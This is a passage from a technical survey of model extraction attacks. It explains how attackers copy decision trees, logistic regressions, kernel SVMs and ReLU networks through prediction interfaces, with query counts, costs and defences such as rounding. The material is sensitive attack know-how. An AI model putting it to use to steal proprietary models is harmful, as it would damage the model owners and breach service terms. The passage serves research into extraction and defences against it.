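A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests, such as whether the size is over 40, until the input reaches an endpoint called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and score, so small changes to an input usually change neither, and there is no smooth formula to solve. But the score depends on the training examples that reached the leaf, so different leaves often have different scores, which an attacker can use to tell which leaf an input has reached.

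For example, suppose a red object of size 50 gets a certain score. The attacker keeps the colour fixed and tries sizes 0 and 100. Both scores differ from the original, so the tree must test size, and a binary search finds that the original score holds between sizes 40 and 60. The attacker then keeps the size fixed and tries other colours. This gives the full set of conditions for one leaf, along with inputs that reach other leaves, where the attacker repeats the procedure.

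The attack is usually more efficient if the service accepts inputs with missing features, as BigML did. A blank input stops at the first test in the tree, and BigML returned a score for that node too. The attacker fills in one feature at a time, and only the feature used in the first test changes the answer. They can then work down the tree one level at a time.

Tramèr and colleagues ran both versions on eight trees that BigML users had made public. The version with blank features agreed with every tree on at least 99.6% of inputs, using between 1,150 and 29,609 queries. Without blank features, the attack could miss a test that separated two leaves with the same score. A tree that predicts how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, and the copy made without blank features agreed with it on 92% of test inputs.

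### Attacks on Amazon and BigML

To attack live services, Tramèr and colleagues trained the target models in their own accounts and then extracted them through the normal query interface. They used public data, and every copy agreed with its target on all the inputs they tested.

| Service | Data set | Model | Queries | Time | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Circles (synthetic) | Logistic regression | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
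| Amazon | Iris flowers | Logistic regression | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Adult (census) | Logistic regression | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |
| BigML | German credit | Decision tree | 1,150 | 631 s | Set by owner |
| BigML | Steak survey | Decision tree | 4,013 | 2,088 s | Set by owner |

The Circles data have only two features, so three queries should have been enough. The attack took 278 because Amazon, by default, divided the range of each numeric feature into bins and gave every bin its own weight. The attackers first had to find the bin edges by changing one feature until the score jumped. They could then send inputs with all but one feature missing. Amazon treated the missing features as zero, so each answer isolated a single weight. The bin edges also reveal something about the training data, because Amazon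 placed them so that each bin held an equal share of the training examples.

Amazon's documentation described only part of this processing. Tramèr and colleagues guessed the rest, ran the attack under each guess, and kept the one whose copy matched the service's answers. An attacker who doesn't know the target's model type can do the same, and can reuse one set of answers to test several guesses.

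The experiments show that the commercial interfaces of 2016 revealed enough to copy these models for a few cents. The experiments are weaker evidence about attacks on a stranger's model, because these models were small and the attackers knew the features.

### When the service returns only labels

A company could respond by returning only labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested this defense on their six logistic regressions. They first tried Lowd and Meek's line search, which took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. That is 50 times as many as with scores. A score with 16 significant digits can carry about 53 bits of information, compared with one bit for a label.

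They also tried retraining, or training a surrogate on the target's labels. The simplest version uses random inputs. Most of these lie far from the target's boundary, so a surrogate trained on the first few already labels most of the rest correctly. A second version uses line searches to find inputs close to the boundary and trains on those.

The third version, adaptive retraining, divides the queries into rounds. The attacker first queries random inputs and trains a surrogate on the answers. In each later round, they query points along the surrogate's own boundary, where its predictions are least certain, and retrain it with the new answers. A classifier with one feature and a threshold between 0 and 1 shows why this helps. Ten random queries typically narrow the threshold down to about a sixth of the range, while ten queries that each go in the middle of the remaining interval narrow it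 down to less than a thousandth.

Adaptive retraining was the best of the three, and with few queries it also beat Lowd and Meek's attack. With 827 queries on average, about 20 per parameter, the surrogate agreed with the target on over 99% of inputs. Lowd and Meek's attack was better once the attacker had enough queries for a line search along every feature. These results should also hold for linear SVMs, whose labels come from the same formula. Adaptive retraining worked about as well when the service converted categories into numerical features itself, whereas Lowd and Meek's attack needs direct control of those features.

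SVMs with a Gaussian kernel were harder to copy. The surrogate needs the right value of $\gamma$, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, so Tramèr and colleagues trained surrogates with different values and kept the best. Adaptive retraining again did best, and with an average of 2,050 queries, the surrogates agreed with their targets on over 99% of inputs. However, two of the six data sets had only two features and none had more than 112, so little can be inferred from the average about a kernel SVM with thousands of features. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) later modified the method for kernel SVMs, partly to avoid line searches, which require a query at every step.

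For softmax models with three or more classes, the attacker needed 26,000 queries on average to exceed 99.9% agreement. Adaptive retraining still did best, but line searches were no better than random queries, perhaps because the attacker had to divide the searches among several boundaries. On neural networks, neither method did much better than random queries. With an average of 108,200 queries, the copies agreed with the targets on 99.16% of test inputs, but Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attack this large would be cheaper than paying for predictions. They didn't test label-only attacks on decision trees.

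### Rounding the scores

A service whose customers need scores could round them. In the earlier example, rounding to two decimals turns the three answers into 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The attacker then calculates $w = (1.95, -0.98)$ and $b = 0.49$, which gives the boundary $x_2 = 1.99x_1 + 0.5$. The true boundary is $x_2 = 2x_1 + 0.5$. Rounding to one decimal gives $x_2 = 2.21x_1 + 0.5$, which is still a usable approximation.

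The attacker can also reduce the damage by choosing queries with care. A small error $\delta$ in the probability changes the calculated total by about

$$\frac{\delta}{p(1-p)}$$

Rounding $p$ to two decimals introduces an error of at most 0.005. This shifts the total by up to 0.02 when $p$ is near 0.5, but by about 0.5 when $p$ is near 0.99. Queries close to the boundary therefore give much more accurate equations, and extra queries help average out the remaining errors.

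Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax models. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies less accurate, but still far better than those from adaptive retraining with labels alone. So rounding to BigML's existing precision gave these models no protection, and a company that wants to make extraction much more expensive has to remove the scores entirely.

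Rounding worked better for some decision trees, because it gives more leaves the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals seriously disrupted the attack on four of the six trees that predicted classes, but the attack on the other two was unaffected until the scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding made no difference for the two trees that predicted numbers, such as medical costs, because every leaf had a different prediction.

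Training methods that protect individual records don't prevent parameter extraction either. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of a training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model contains no information about anyone in the training set, but an attacker can still recover all its parameters from $d + 1$ scores.

### Support vector machines served under encryption

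Some services use cryptography to keep both the customer's input and the company's model private. With homomorphic encryption, for example, the customer encrypts the input, the server does its calculations without decrypting it, and the customer decrypts the result without seeing the model's parameters.

But the customer still has to get the right answer, and equation solving uses only inputs and answers. If the encrypted service returns 0.924 for $(1, 0)$, the customer learns as much about the weights as they would from an ordinary service. *Silently Learning your Support Vector Machines Models*, a student project outline from TU Darmstadt, describes these as attacks on the "ideal functionality". Even a perfectly secure protocol has to deliver the model's output, and the attacker can follow every rule of the protocol. Encryption may make the attack harder to notice, because a server that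 can't read the queries can count them but can't check whether they look suspicious.

*Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models* (Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko, 2019) demonstrated this on SVMs and on support vector regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. A linear support vector regression model returns $w \cdot x + b$, so the attacker doesn't have to take a logarithm. The query at the origin gives $b$, and one query per feature gives the weights. With a quadratic kernel, the output also includes squares and products of features. That makes $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ coefficients for $d$ features, or 66 for ten, but the equations are still linear in them.

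Reith and colleagues mainly targeted an encrypted service for finding a phone's position inside a building, which Zhang, Chow and colleagues proposed in *Privacy-Preserving Wi-Fi Fingerprinting Indoor Localization* (2016). The phone measures nearby Wi-Fi signals, and the server calculates the position from them. The scheme was meant to hide the phone's location from the server and the server's data about the building from the phone. Reith and colleagues extracted what they call a "highly accurate model" with 854 queries, and estimated that the attack would take seven minutes over the internet and cost $0.09. That estimate uses Amazon's price for ordinary predictions. An encrypted service would probably charge more because it needs far more computation, but even at 100 times the price the attack would cost only $9.

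An attacker who breaks the protocol's rules may be able to learn more. *SEEK* (2022) describes an attack that tampers with the encrypted calculation inside a neural network. The attack recovers the exact parameters from labels alone, with about 50 queries per parameter, however many layers the network has. Here the protocol introduces a weakness that an unencrypted service would not have.

### What has changed since 2016

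The Amazon service in these experiments is no longer open to new customers. AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* directs them to SageMaker AI, a platform where developers build their own models and deploy them on Amazon's servers. On such platforms, the developer's setup largely determines whether callers see a probability or only a label, so the 2016 list of services that return scores doesn't show what a given model returns in 2026. If a logistic regression returns precise probabilities, the $d + 1$ equations can still be solved for its parameters.

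In August 2026, the USENIX Security Symposium gave Tramèr and colleagues' paper its Test of Time Award, which goes to papers at least ten years old that have had a lasting impact on their field. Ristenpart, a co-author, says in the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* (2026) that designing interfaces to resist extraction remains a challenge, including for the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT.

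Researchers have also studied what attackers can learn from explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports a result by Otto and colleagues that one such explanation can be enough to recover a linear classifier, if the service returns the nearest input with a different outcome, measured by Euclidean distance.

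The classifier with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$ shows why. For the input $(1, 0)$, the nearest point on the boundary is $(0, 0.5)$. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the difference between the two points, $(1, -0.5)$, has the same direction as $w$. The boundary passes through $(0, 0.5)$, which gives an intercept of 0.25. The attacker now has the classifier $x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.25$, which is the original divided by two and gives each input the same label as the original. If the service instead returns a point some distance beyond the boundary, so that the advice still holds after small changes to the model or the input, the attacker needs more queries to locate the boundary.

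## Kernel support vector machines: recovering the boundary from labels alone

The shortest path from an input to a linear boundary has the same direction as $w$, wherever on the boundary it ends. A kernel SVM has a curved boundary, so measuring its direction once isn't enough. But the way the direction changes from place to place depends on the support vectors. In *Deconstructing Kernel Machines* (2014), Ali, Rushdi and Ho worked out how much an outsider can learn from these changes when the classifier returns only $+1$ or $-1$. They asked four questions, in increasing order of difficulty:

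1. Which kernel does the classifier use?
2. Which subspace do the support vectors span?
3. How many support vectors are there?
4. What are the support vectors?

The subspace is the set of all weighted sums of the support vectors. With three features and two support vectors, for example, it is normally a plane through the origin.

Ali and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the $d$ features, can query any combination of real values, and already has a few positive inputs. The kernel must be linear, quadratic, cubic, hyperbolic tangent or Gaussian. The number of support vectors, $m$, must be smaller than $d$, and no support vector may be a weighted sum of the others. They also intended the method for users who want to upgrade a classifier without its source code, and for reviewers who want to check that a program submitted with a paper implements the paper's algorithm.

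### Measuring the direction of a curved boundary

The attacker first has to find a point on the boundary. Lowd and Meek searched along one feature at a time, but Ali and colleagues search along the straight line between any positive point and any negative point. The boundary must cross this line, so the attacker can find the crossing by binary search, which Ali and colleagues call bracketing. If the two points start at a distance of 1, about 21 queries locate the boundary to within a millionth, however many features there are.

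The attacker next finds the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. A small patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat, so the attacker can treat it as a plane. They draw a sphere of radius $\delta$ around the boundary point, find positive and negative points on the sphere, and bisect between them to get new boundary points less than $\delta$ away. After collecting about $2d$ of these points, the attacker fits a plane to them and takes the direction in which they vary least as the normal.

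If $\delta$ is too large, the patch bends noticeably, and if $\delta$ is too small, the bisection error $\varepsilon$ tilts the fitted plane. Ali and colleagues used $\delta = 10^{-3}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, for which their formula gives an angular error of about 0.03°. This pairing is sensible because a surface that curves like a sphere of radius 1 departs from its tangent plane by $\delta^2/2 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ at the edge of the patch, about as much as the bisection error. In their tests with $\varepsilon$ fixed, $\delta = 10^{-3}$ was the best radius, though it was also the largest they tried.

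Some neural networks have boundaries that consist of flat pieces, and attackers can look for the places where one piece meets the next, as Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) explain in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*

### How the normals reveal the support vectors

Write the SVM's total as

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \beta_i\, k(x_i, x) + b$$

where the $x_i$ are the support vectors and $\beta_i = \alpha_i y_i$. The boundary is where $g(x) = 0$, and the normal has the direction of the gradient of $g$. The polynomial and hyperbolic tangent kernels depend on $x$ only through its inner product with each support vector, so $k(x_i, x) = h(x_i \cdot x)$ for some function $h$. Then

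$$\nabla g(x) = \sum_i \beta_i\, h'(x_i \cdot x)\, x_i$$

This is a weighted sum of the support vectors. The weights change with $x$, but the normal never leaves the subspace.

Take three features, the quadratic kernel $(x_i \cdot x + 1)^2$, and the support vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ with coefficients $1$ and $-1$. With $b = -5$, the boundary is

$$(x_1 + 1)^2 - (x_2 + 1)^2 = 5$$

The points $(2, 1, 7)$ and $(2, -3, 4)$ are both on the boundary. The normals there are $(6, -4, 0)$ and $(6, 4, 0)$, and the third component is zero at every other boundary point too. The attacker can therefore tell that the support vectors lie in the plane of the first two features.

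With more features, the subspace is usually tilted relative to the axes, so the attacker can't just look for zeros. Instead, they make the measured normals the columns of a matrix $N$ and compute its singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions and a singular value for each, which measures how far the normals extend in that direction. Without measurement error, exactly $m$ singular values are nonzero, and their directions span the subspace. Small errors make the others slightly nonzero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the singular values.

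The linear kernel is an exception because $h'$ is always 1, so every normal is the same vector, $w$. This vector is all the attacker needs to copy the classifier, but it doesn't show how many support vectors went into $w$ or what subspace they span.

With the Gaussian kernel, the gradient also contains $x$ itself:

$$\nabla g(x) = 2\gamma \Big( \sum_i \beta_i\, k(x_i, x)\, x_i \; - \; x \sum_i \beta_i\, k(x_i, x) \Big)$$

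On the boundary, the last sum equals $-b$, so the normal is a vector in the subspace plus a multiple of $bx$. If the two support vectors in the example belonged to a Gaussian SVM, the third component of the normal would be $2\gamma b x_3$ before scaling. The normals would then usually point out of the plane, and a singular value decomposition of them would overestimate the dimension of the subspace.

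The attacker knows $x$ but not the right multiple to subtract. They can measure only the direction of the gradient, not its length, so the multiple differs from point to point. Ali and colleagues choose the multiples $t_1, \ldots, t_s$ that make the corrected normals fit into as few dimensions as possible:

$$\min_{t_1, \ldots, t_s} \ \text{rank}\,\big[\, n_1 - t_1 x_1, \ \ldots, \ n_s - t_s x_s \,\big]$$

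Here $x_j$ is the $j$th sampled boundary point rather than a support vector, and $n_j$ is the normal to the boundary at that point. Minimising a rank is NP-hard in general, so Ali and colleagues minimise the sum of the singular values instead, which standard convex optimisation can do efficiently. The two problems often have the same solution. The researchers assumed that they do here when counting queries, but couldn't prove it.

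### Identifying the kernel and rebuilding the boundary

The attacker can already tell a Gaussian kernel from the others because only the Gaussian needs a correction. To distinguish the rest, the attacker looks at a two-dimensional slice of the feature space, such as the plane through the origin and two points on either side of the boundary. In this slice, the boundary is a straight line for a linear kernel, a quadratic curve for a quadratic kernel, and a cubic curve for a cubic kernel. For a hyperbolic tangent kernel, it is usually none of these. The attacker finds points on the boundary by bisection and tries to fit polynomials of degree one, two and three to them.

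Ali and colleagues recommend at least nine points per slice, because a cubic in two variables has ten coefficients and multiplying them all by the same nonzero number leaves the curve unchanged. But any nine points lie on some cubic, so a good fit is evidence that the curve is cubic only if there are more than nine. One slice may also give an unusually simple curve, so the attacker takes several and uses the majority result. The number of queries for this step doesn't depend on $d$.

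Finding the subspace takes at least $m$ normals with about $2d$ boundary points each, so the number of queries is $O(dm)$. For a polynomial kernel, the attacker can then rebuild the whole boundary. Moving an input at right angles to the subspace doesn't change its inner product with any support vector, so the label depends only on the input's position within the subspace. There the boundary is a polynomial in $m$ variables instead of $d$, and fitting it takes a further $O(m^3)$ queries for a cubic kernel.

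An attacker could instead fit a polynomial in all $d$ features directly. For $d = 100$ and degree 3, Ali and colleagues estimate that this would take about a million boundary points and require inverting a matrix with a million rows and columns. Their estimate is an order of magnitude; the exact number of coefficients is 176,851. With $m = 20$ support vectors, their own method would need at least 4,000 boundary points for the normals and about 1,770 for the polynomial. But the number of points needed for direct fitting doesn't depend on $m$, and for quadratic kernels direct fitting takes fewer points than their method once $m$ exceeds about a quarter of $d$.

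Having the exact boundary still doesn't always reveal the support vectors. The example above satisfies

$$(x_1+1)^2 - (x_2+1)^2 = 4\left(\tfrac{5}{8}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{8}x_2 + 1\right)^2 - 4\left(\tfrac{3}{8}x_1 + \tfrac{5}{8}x_2 + 1\right)^2$$

so an SVM with support vectors $(\tfrac{5}{8}, \tfrac{3}{8}, 0)$ and $(\tfrac{3}{8}, \tfrac{5}{8}, 0)$ would label every input in the same way, and no query could tell the two apart. Ali and colleagues call such replacements quasi-support vectors. They are enough for a working copy but are not the training examples.

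This ambiguity shouldn't arise for cubic kernels under their assumptions, though they describe it as general. By a standard uniqueness theorem for tensors, a sum of cubes built from linearly independent vectors can't be rewritten as a different sum with the same number of terms. An attacker with exact measurements could therefore recover the real support vectors, which are part of the training data.

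### Tests on random and trained models

In the first experiment, Ali and colleagues generated 100 SVMs for each kernel they tested, each with 30 features and 12 random support vectors. They measured 100 normals per model, far more than the minimum of 12. Each model took 60,000 to 70,000 queries and a few minutes of computing. The query count is consistent with the method, since 100 normals at 60 boundary points each require 6,000 points, and bisecting across a sphere of radius $10^{-3}$ takes about 11 queries per point.

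The recovered subspaces for polynomial kernels were typically within about 8° of the true ones, compared with 0.03° for a single normal. The error is probably much larger because the normals extend only slightly in some directions of the subspace, where small errors matter more. For the Gaussian kernel, the recovered subspace was far from the true one until rank minimisation was applied.

They report that the kernel test is close to 100% reliable for polynomial kernels and about 80% reliable for Gaussian and hyperbolic tangent kernels. In this experiment, the test classified a kernel as Gaussian whenever neither a quadratic nor a cubic fitted well, so it would presumably have misclassified a polynomial of degree four as Gaussian.

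In the second experiment, Ali and colleagues trained a cubic SVM on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to distinguish 2s from 0s, 5s, 7s and 8s. It had 275 support vectors. A vote over 200 slices identified the kernel correctly, and the singular values dropped after the 275th, matching the number of support vectors. With 784 pixels per image, finding 275 normals takes more than 430,000 boundary points, or over four million queries. Rebuilding the boundary as well would require fitting a polynomial with about 3.5 million coefficients, and they reported only the subspace for this model.

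Ali and colleagues did rebuild the boundary of a smaller model, a quadratic SVM with 48 support vectors that recognised the digit 1 from images compressed to 60 features. The original accepted 97.3% of the 1s in the test set and rejected 99.2% of the other digits. The copy accepted all the 1s but rejected only 96.3% of the others. The two models must therefore have disagreed on at least 2.7% of the 1s and 2.9% of the other digits, so fidelity was at most about 97%. Ali and colleagues describe the copy as slightly better, but it probably made more errors overall, because the other digits came from eight classes and so probably outnumbered the 1s.

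Direct fitting would also have needed fewer boundary points in this case. A quadratic in 60 variables has 1,891 coefficients, while the 800 normals in the experiment would have taken 96,000 boundary points at the usual $2d$ per normal. The copy was still good enough for Ali and colleagues to build on. They retrained it to accept 8s as well, and the new model accepted 92.3% of them while still rejecting 97.9% of the digits it was supposed to reject.

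### Where trained models break the assumptions

Ali and colleagues considered it generally true that an SVM has fewer support vectors than features. But this depends on how large and how noisy the training set is. In the training problem from the first section, the optimal coefficients satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = w \cdot w + C \sum_i \xi_i$$

and no $\alpha_i$ can exceed $C$. The number of support vectors is therefore at least $\sum_i \xi_i$, the total slack. A training example well on the wrong side of the boundary, with a total of $-1$ instead of $+1$, contributes a slack of 2.

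*Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* (Steinwart, 2003) shows that, with a Gaussian kernel and noisy data, the share of training examples that become support vectors tends to twice the Bayes risk, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. This holds as the training set grows and the penalty on long weight vectors shrinks slowly enough. The share is usually higher for polynomial kernels. If the best possible spam filter would get 5% of messages wrong, about 10% of a large training set will be support vectors. With 10,000 messages, that is about 1,000 support vectors, too many for the attack if the filter uses 500 features.

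The digit data are much cleaner. Steinwart showed that for noise-free data, in a variant with $b$ fixed at zero, the number of support vectors grows more slowly than the training set. Of the 1,000 digit images, 275 were support vectors. At the same proportion, 3,000 images would produce 825 support vectors, more than the number of pixels, although the proportion should fall as the training set grows.

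Having many features doesn't guarantee few support vectors, either. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, studied linear problems with so many features that every training example becomes a support vector. In these problems, $m$ is smaller than $d$ only if there are fewer training examples than features.

When $m$ is at least $d$, the support vectors normally span the whole feature space. The singular values then show no drop, and the attacker learns only that there are at least $d$ support vectors. The attacker can still fit a polynomial boundary directly, but for a Gaussian kernel the method reveals almost nothing beyond the type of kernel.

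The attack also needs exact, repeatable answers, because a single wrong label can send a bisection into the wrong half. Random answers might therefore work as a defence. The attacker must also be able to adjust the inputs very finely. Two different ordinary digital images differ by at least one brightness level in one pixel, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is four times the radius of the sphere in which Ali and colleagues collect their boundary points, so a service that accepts only such images would block this way of measuring normals. A service whose features only record whether a word is present would block it too.

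An attacker does not always need direct control of the features. Ali and Ho (2014), in *Deconstructing Binary Classifiers in Computer Vision*, attacked the pedestrian detector in OpenCV, a public image-processing library. The detector converts each image into counts of edge directions and passes these to a linear SVM. Ali and Ho knew the general kind of feature but not the settings, so they listed about 100 candidate settings. They blended accepted images with rejected ones until they had pairs of near-identical images with different labels, then computed the features of these pairs under each candidate. A linear classifier could separate the accepted images from the rejected ones only with the right settings. From 10,000 pairs, they recovered weights that had a correlation of about 0.99 with the detector's true weights. They reported an angle of about 2° between the two sets of weights,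 although a correlation of exactly 0.99 would mean 8°.

An attacker who can't make up inputs and has to choose from an existing collection may need many labels to learn even a linear classifier. If the classifier uses $d$ features and flags a share $p$ of the inputs, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves that the attacker may need on the order of $d/p$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 features and a filter that flags one input in a thousand, that is around 100,000 labels. Line searches with freely chosen inputs would take a few thousand.

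An attacker who can choose any input still has no guarantee of recovering a curved boundary efficiently. A polynomial classifier might accept a tiny region separate from the one the attacker knows about, and the attacker may have to find it by luck. In *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions*, Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can learn such classifiers efficiently from labels in the worst case, and that limited information about derivatives doesn't solve the problem when there are two or more features. The counts of Ali and colleagues are therefore estimates for typical boundaries and aren't guaranteed to hold for every boundary.

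### What remains hidden with a Gaussian kernel

For a Gaussian SVM with few enough support vectors, Ali and colleagues recover the type of kernel, the subspace and the number of support vectors. They leave recovering $\gamma$, the coefficients, the support vectors and the boundary to future research. They don't recover these for the hyperbolic tangent kernel either.

Their analysis does suggest a way to go further with the Gaussian. Suppose the attacker starts at a point $p$ in the subspace and moves a distance $q$ at right angles to it. This multiplies every kernel value by $e^{-\gamma q^2}$, so if the label changes at distance $q$, then

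$$\sum_i \beta_i\, k(x_i, p) = -b\, e^{\gamma q^2}$$

The left side is the SVM's score at $p$, apart from the constant. By measuring $q$ with bisection, an attacker turns a series of labels into a score, up to the unknown $\gamma$ and the overall scale. This works for any $p$ whose label differs from the label the SVM gives very distant inputs. It still requires exact answers and fewer support vectors than features, and Ali and colleagues didn't try it.

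Scores of this kind would be valuable because they can reveal the support vectors. In *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) start with random guesses for the training points and coefficients and adjust them until the resulting model's scores match the target's. They prove that, for Gaussian and many other kernels, a perfect match on slightly more than $n(d+2)$ random queries recovers every training point the model uses, where $n$ is the number of points guessed and must be at least the number the model uses. The result doesn't require $m$ to be smaller than $d$. However, the attacker needs to know the kernel, and the proof doesn't guarantee that adjusting the guesses will produce a perfect match.

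Barzilai and colleagues trained a Gaussian SVM on 500 celebrity photographs. They could pair about half of the photographs with a reconstruction, but only 3.4% had a reconstruction that met their standard for high quality, compared with 40% for a Gaussian regression model trained on the same kind of data.

An attacker who only wants a working copy of the classifier doesn't need its support vectors. The retraining attacks of Tramèr and colleagues use only labels, and they don't depend on how many support vectors the target has.

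## Neural networks: recovering parameters and copying behaviour

Tramèr and colleagues copied small neural networks by adjusting all of the copy's parameters together, but this method could get stuck before the match was exact. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the network's parameters like a cipher's secret key and measured the weights one unit at a time.

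### The points where a unit switches on

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, as a linear classifier does, and then passes the total $z$ through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which returns $z$ when it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off").

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input. The output bends only at inputs where some unit's total is exactly zero. Carlini and colleagues call these inputs critical points.

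Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 - 2) - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 + 1) + 3$$

The attacker sees only $f(x)$. They hold $x_2$ at 0 and raise $x_1$ from 0. The output falls with slope $-1$ until $x_1 = 1$, then rises with slope 5. To find the bend, they measure the output and the slope on either side and calculate where the two straight lines meet. If the true output at that point differs from the calculated one, more than one unit has switched, and they search a shorter interval.

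At the critical point $(1, 0)$, the attacker measures how much the slope changes in three directions.

- Along $x_1$, it changes by 6.
- Along $x_2$, it changes by 3.
- Along the diagonal, where both features rise together, it changes by 3.

The second unit stays on throughout, so its contribution cancels and these numbers depend only on the first unit. From the first two, the sizes of its weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The diagonal change is $6 - 3$, whereas weights of the same sign would give $6 + 3 = 9$, so the signs are opposite and the weights are $(2, -1)$, up to scale. The total is zero at $(1, 0)$, so the bias is $-2$ on the same scale.

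The sign of the scaling factor matters, but its size doesn't, because the next layer can compensate for it. Since $\max(0, z) = \max(0, -z) + z$, a unit that is on where this one is off produces the same bend. To find out which side is on, the attacker starts at $(1, 0)$ and moves first to $(2, -1)$, then from the same starting point to $(0, 1)$. Neither move changes the second unit's total. The output rises from 1 to 10 in the first case and stays at 1 in the second, so the first unit is off at $(0, 1)$. Once the attacker has both units, they can solve for the rest of the network as a linear model.

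### Deeper networks

With several hidden layers, the attacker recovers one layer at a time, using the layers already recovered to calculate the next layer's inputs. A single bend doesn't show which layer caused it, so the attacker identifies first-layer weights by looking for those that turn up repeatedly. Measurements at two critical points of the same first-layer unit give the same weights, while those for a deeper unit depend on which earlier units are on and usually look unrelated. At any one input, about half of the units feeding into a deeper unit are off, which hides the weights on those connections, so the attacker has to combine measurements from several critical points.

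Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues could measure first-layer weights to within about $10^{-6}$, but the error grew to $10^{-4}$ in the second layer, which could make the third impossible to recover. They fixed this by calculating where a recovered unit should switch, searching nearby for where it actually does, and solving for the weights again.

The signs were harder to recover. The test in the example changed one unit's total while keeping the other's fixed, which is generally impossible if a layer has more units than inputs. Carlini and colleagues say that almost all interesting networks have such a layer. For these networks, they tried every combination of signs in a layer and kept the one that fitted the critical points of the next layer. The number of combinations grows from about a million for a layer of 20 units to about $10^{77}$ for a layer of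 256.

| Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 602,000 | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 | $7 \times 10^{-13}$ |

These copies are almost exact, and the errors are upper limits over a large region of inputs, including unusual ones. For the two networks with a single hidden layer, an earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used at most half as many queries but left far larger errors. Carlini and colleagues' attack saved queries on deeper networks. It needed about 140,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, while an earlier method by Rolnick and Körding sent about 34 million and failed to recover the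 network in ten attempts.

The largest network in the table took about 30 queries per parameter and under an hour. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the queries would have cost about $1,500, compared with six cents for the largest of Tramèr and colleagues' two-class logistic regressions.

The attacker had to know how many layers and units the network had, be able to send any real-valued input, and see the full output, calculated in 64-bit arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues expected later work to relax many of their assumptions, but considered piecewise linearity essential. They acknowledged that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break the attack.

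### Finding the signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine each unit's sign separately, without trying every combination. The attacker starts at a critical point of the unit and picks a small change to the input, called a wiggle, that alters this unit's total much more than the others'. The unit switches on and passes the change along in one direction, but stays off and blocks it in the opposite direction. The direction that changes the output more is therefore probably the one that switches the unit on. Other units can hide the difference, so the attacker repeats the test at many critical points, of which 200 were enough in practice.

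The wiggle test is less reliable in the last hidden layer. A unit there with a small outgoing weight has little effect on the output for any input, so repeating the test doesn't help. For this layer, Canales-Martínez and colleagues find all the signs at once by solving a system of linear equations.

They tested their methods on a network that classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. It had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units, and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs, the step that had made extracting large networks impractical, took 32 minutes on a computer with 256 cores. The experiment covered only the signs. A full extraction would take longer because the attacker would also have to measure the weights with the method of Carlini and colleagues.

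A unit that never switches on or off has no critical point to find. This matters little when the classifier returns scores, because a unit that is always off has no effect on the output, and one that is always on behaves linearly, so the next layer's recovered weights can absorb its contribution.

The attack also works if the service returns probabilities, because the bends remain visible in them. It extends to other activations with sharp bends, but not to smooth ones, which have no critical points. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) recovered networks whose units have an adjustable slope for negative inputs, where a ReLU is flat. It did so even when the service returned only the highest few probabilities, but did not solve the case where the service returns only a label.

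Fefferman proved in 1994 that, for networks with smooth sigmoid units, perfect knowledge of the output determines the weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units. This result doesn't give an attacker a practical way to calculate the weights from a limited number of queries.

### Bends in the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure the slope of the network's output, but can find the decision boundary by bisection. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and bends where a unit switches on or off.

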